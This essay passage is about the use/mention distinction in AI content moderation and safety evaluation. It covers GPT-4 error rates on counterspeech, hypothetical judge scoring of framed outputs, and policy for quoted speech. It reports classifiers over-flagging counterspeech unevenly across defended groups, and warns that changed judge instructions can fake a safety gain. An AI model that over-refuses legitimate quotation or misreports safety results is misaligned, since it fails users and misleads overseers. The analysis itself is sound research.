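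Fictional speeches vary a lot in how much harm they can do when copied out of the story. Many villains' speeches depend on the plot or attack people who don't exist, and a crude caricature of a bigot is unlikely to recruit anyone. But a calm, fluent speech that blames a real minority for a real problem keeps almost all of its potential for harm. A practical test is to ask whether the speech would be harmful if someone posted it without the story. A drawback of this test is that better-written speeches do worse on it. A serious novelist wants the demagogue to be persuasive, because readers who find him ridiculous won't understand why the crowd followed him.

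Harmful words can do harm even when the quotation or story around them is left intact. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people can use mention to hide what they really mean and counterspeech to harass those they disagree with. People have long spread rumours by claiming only to repeat what others say. The paper also cites research on online discussion which found that people struggle to tell whether a writer is mentioning a fact or stating an opinion, and that the conversation is then more likely to turn hostile. So some readers will take a quoted claim as the author's own even when they see the full story or news report.

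### Instructions work whoever gives them

The objection fails completely for dangerous instructions. Suppose a chemist in a thriller explains to an apprentice how to make a poison. If the steps are correct and complete, a reader who follows them gets the poison, even though the chemist is fictional and even if the author disapproves of him. The same is true when a historian quotes the procedure from a captured notebook, or a safety manual prints it under a warning.

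On Searle's account, fiction suspends a speaker's usual commitment to the truth. This matters for a hateful claim, because part of its harm comes from somebody sincerely asserting it. But a harmful procedure works if it is accurate, whether or not anyone vouches for it, and the reader can check by trying it.

Fiction offers a little protection because novelists get technical details wrong and aren't held responsible for them, so a reader would be foolish to trust a chemical recipe found in a thriller. But this protection depends on the chemistry being wrong, and a capable model told to be realistic may get it right.

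A story rarely needs the technical details. A scene with a chemist and his apprentice works because of the chemist's confidence and the apprentice's fear, and readers who can't check the quantities won't miss them. A model can therefore write the scene and leave the procedure vague without weakening the novel much. This doesn't work for hateful speech, because a model that writes "he made a racist speech" in place of the speech leaves out what the scene was about.

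### The cost of blocking mentions

Blocking harmful words even in quotations and fiction would cause harm. A history student who wants to know why a speech worked has to read it, and a novel about a racist town would be dishonest if no one in it said anything racist. Content moderators need to discuss the posts they judge. People who answer abuse online often have to repeat some of it to explain what is wrong with it.

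Gligorić and colleagues measured how often automatic systems in use in 2023 and 2024 failed such people. In one task, the system had to classify a text as using or mentioning hateful or false language. In the other, it had to detect hate speech or misinformation, as a moderation system would. Both tasks mixed hateful or misleading posts with replies that argued against them.

| Question and system | Replies wrongly counted as use or as harmful | Harmful posts missed |
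|---|---|---|
| Used or mentioned? (hate), GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| Used or mentioned? (hate), GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| Hate speech?, Perspective toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Hate speech?, GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Used or mentioned? (misinformation), GPT-4 | 23.4% | 3.9% |
| Misinformation?, GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

Judging from the percentages, the hate-speech figures come from only about 90 replies, and several have a margin of error of seven to nine points. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use, but only 4.5% of those it had correctly recognized as mention. This fits the idea that confusing use with mention causes the false alarms, though some replies may be hard to judge on both tasks.

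GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies that defended Jewish people and 9.1% of those that defended people of colour, but under 1% of those that defended migrants. A moderation system with these errors would silence people who defend some groups far more often than people who defend others.

Quotation marks, which a writer might add to be safe, were associated with more false alarms. On misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of replies with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. The gap for hate speech was similar (28.6% with quotation marks and 7.2% without), but the 28.6% apparently comes from two flagged replies out of seven. Gligorić and colleagues had expected something like this, because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. Replies that openly called a claim a lie or fake news were flagged less often than replies that corrected it politely.

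When researchers explained the difference between use and mention to GPT-4, gave it examples and had it reason step by step, its false alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. It caught 77.6% of real hate speech, down from 80.0%. Newer models seem to make this distinction even better, so confusion between use and mention is now a weaker reason to block all harmful words.

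### What the judge counts

A judge that separates use from mention perfectly creates a different problem. It can make a high framed rate disappear.

Suppose a model continues 1,000 prompts that open a rally scene. In 300 of the continuations, a character makes a hateful speech, and in 60 of those, the speech attacks an invented people. The table applies five questions to these outputs. The last three rows use GPT-4's error rates from the study of counterspeech and assume that the judge makes no mistakes on the other 700 outputs.

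| Question for the judge | Outputs counted | Measured framed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain a hateful speech? | 300 | 30% |
| Would the speech be harmful if someone posted it alone? | 240 | 24% |
| Is hateful language used or mentioned? | 60 | 6% |
| Is this text hate speech? | 27 | 2.7% |
| Is this text hate speech? (after instructions on use and mention) | 5 | 0.5% |

The last two rows differ only in the judge's instructions. Teaching the judge to recognize mention cut the measured rate by more than four-fifths, although the model wrote exactly the same speeches. A developer who made that improvement between two versions of a model could report a large gain in safety that never happened. (The low rows are probably too low in practice, since a villain's monologue doesn't argue against itself as counterspeech does, and GPT-4 would likely flag it more often.)

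The first two questions suit the framed rate. The prompt already makes the words in a framed output a mention, so asking the judge to confirm this adds no information. A developer needs to know whether the model produced the content and whether it would do harm elsewhere.

For the unframed rate, by contrast, the judge must tell use from mention, because a good answer may quote a hateful claim to refute it. If the judge misses a fifth of real hate speech, as GPT-4 did, a true unframed rate of 0.5% would be measured as 0.4%, before counting false alarms. The judge needs different questions for the framed and unframed rates, so a single toxicity score for both kinds of prompt can't measure either rate well.

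None of these scores measures offence. A slur in a story may count as one harmful output under the first question and none under the third, while the Italian ratings would put it somewhere in between. A test of slurs could ask people in the targeted groups to rate the outputs with and without the frame. This would at least measure the harm that the philosophers disagree about.

### Rules for quoted and invented speech

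Online platforms have had to make rules about this, and Gligorić and colleagues quote two from 2023. TikTok banned harassment, even in reply to harassment, but allowed counterspeech that doesn't harass. Facebook acknowledged that publishers use the site to challenge ideas and practices, and advised them how to word their posts so that its classifier wouldn't mistake the posts for hate speech. This advice leaves the people answering abuse to work around the classifier's errors.

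The question is harder for a company that develops a language model than for a platform. A platform judges text that a person has already written, and can look at the thread and the account it came from. The developer decides whether the model should write the text at all, usually knowing only what the user says it is for, and anyone can claim to be writing a novel.

The differences between dangerous instructions, slurs and propaganda suggest different rules for each. The rule for dangerous instructions can ignore the frame, since readers can use the instructions either way and stories rarely suffer without the details. The rule for slurs can depend on whether the exact word matters to the task, as it does in a translation or a historical quotation, and otherwise allow a euphemism. Any rule for propaganda will lead to some mistakes, because a propagandist can request a speech as part of a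 story, just as a novelist would. Refusing enough of these requests to stop propagandists would also block some novelists, while granting all of them would supply propagandists with speeches.

In some of these cases, it helps to ask whether the harmful text already exists. A student who pastes in a 1930s speech and asks for a translation or an analysis already has the speech, so the model's answer adds little that could do harm, though a translation can bring the speech to new readers. A user who asks for a new speech in the same style, about a group in his own town, gets something that didn't exist before. Both requests involve only mention, but a developer has more reason to examine the second closely.
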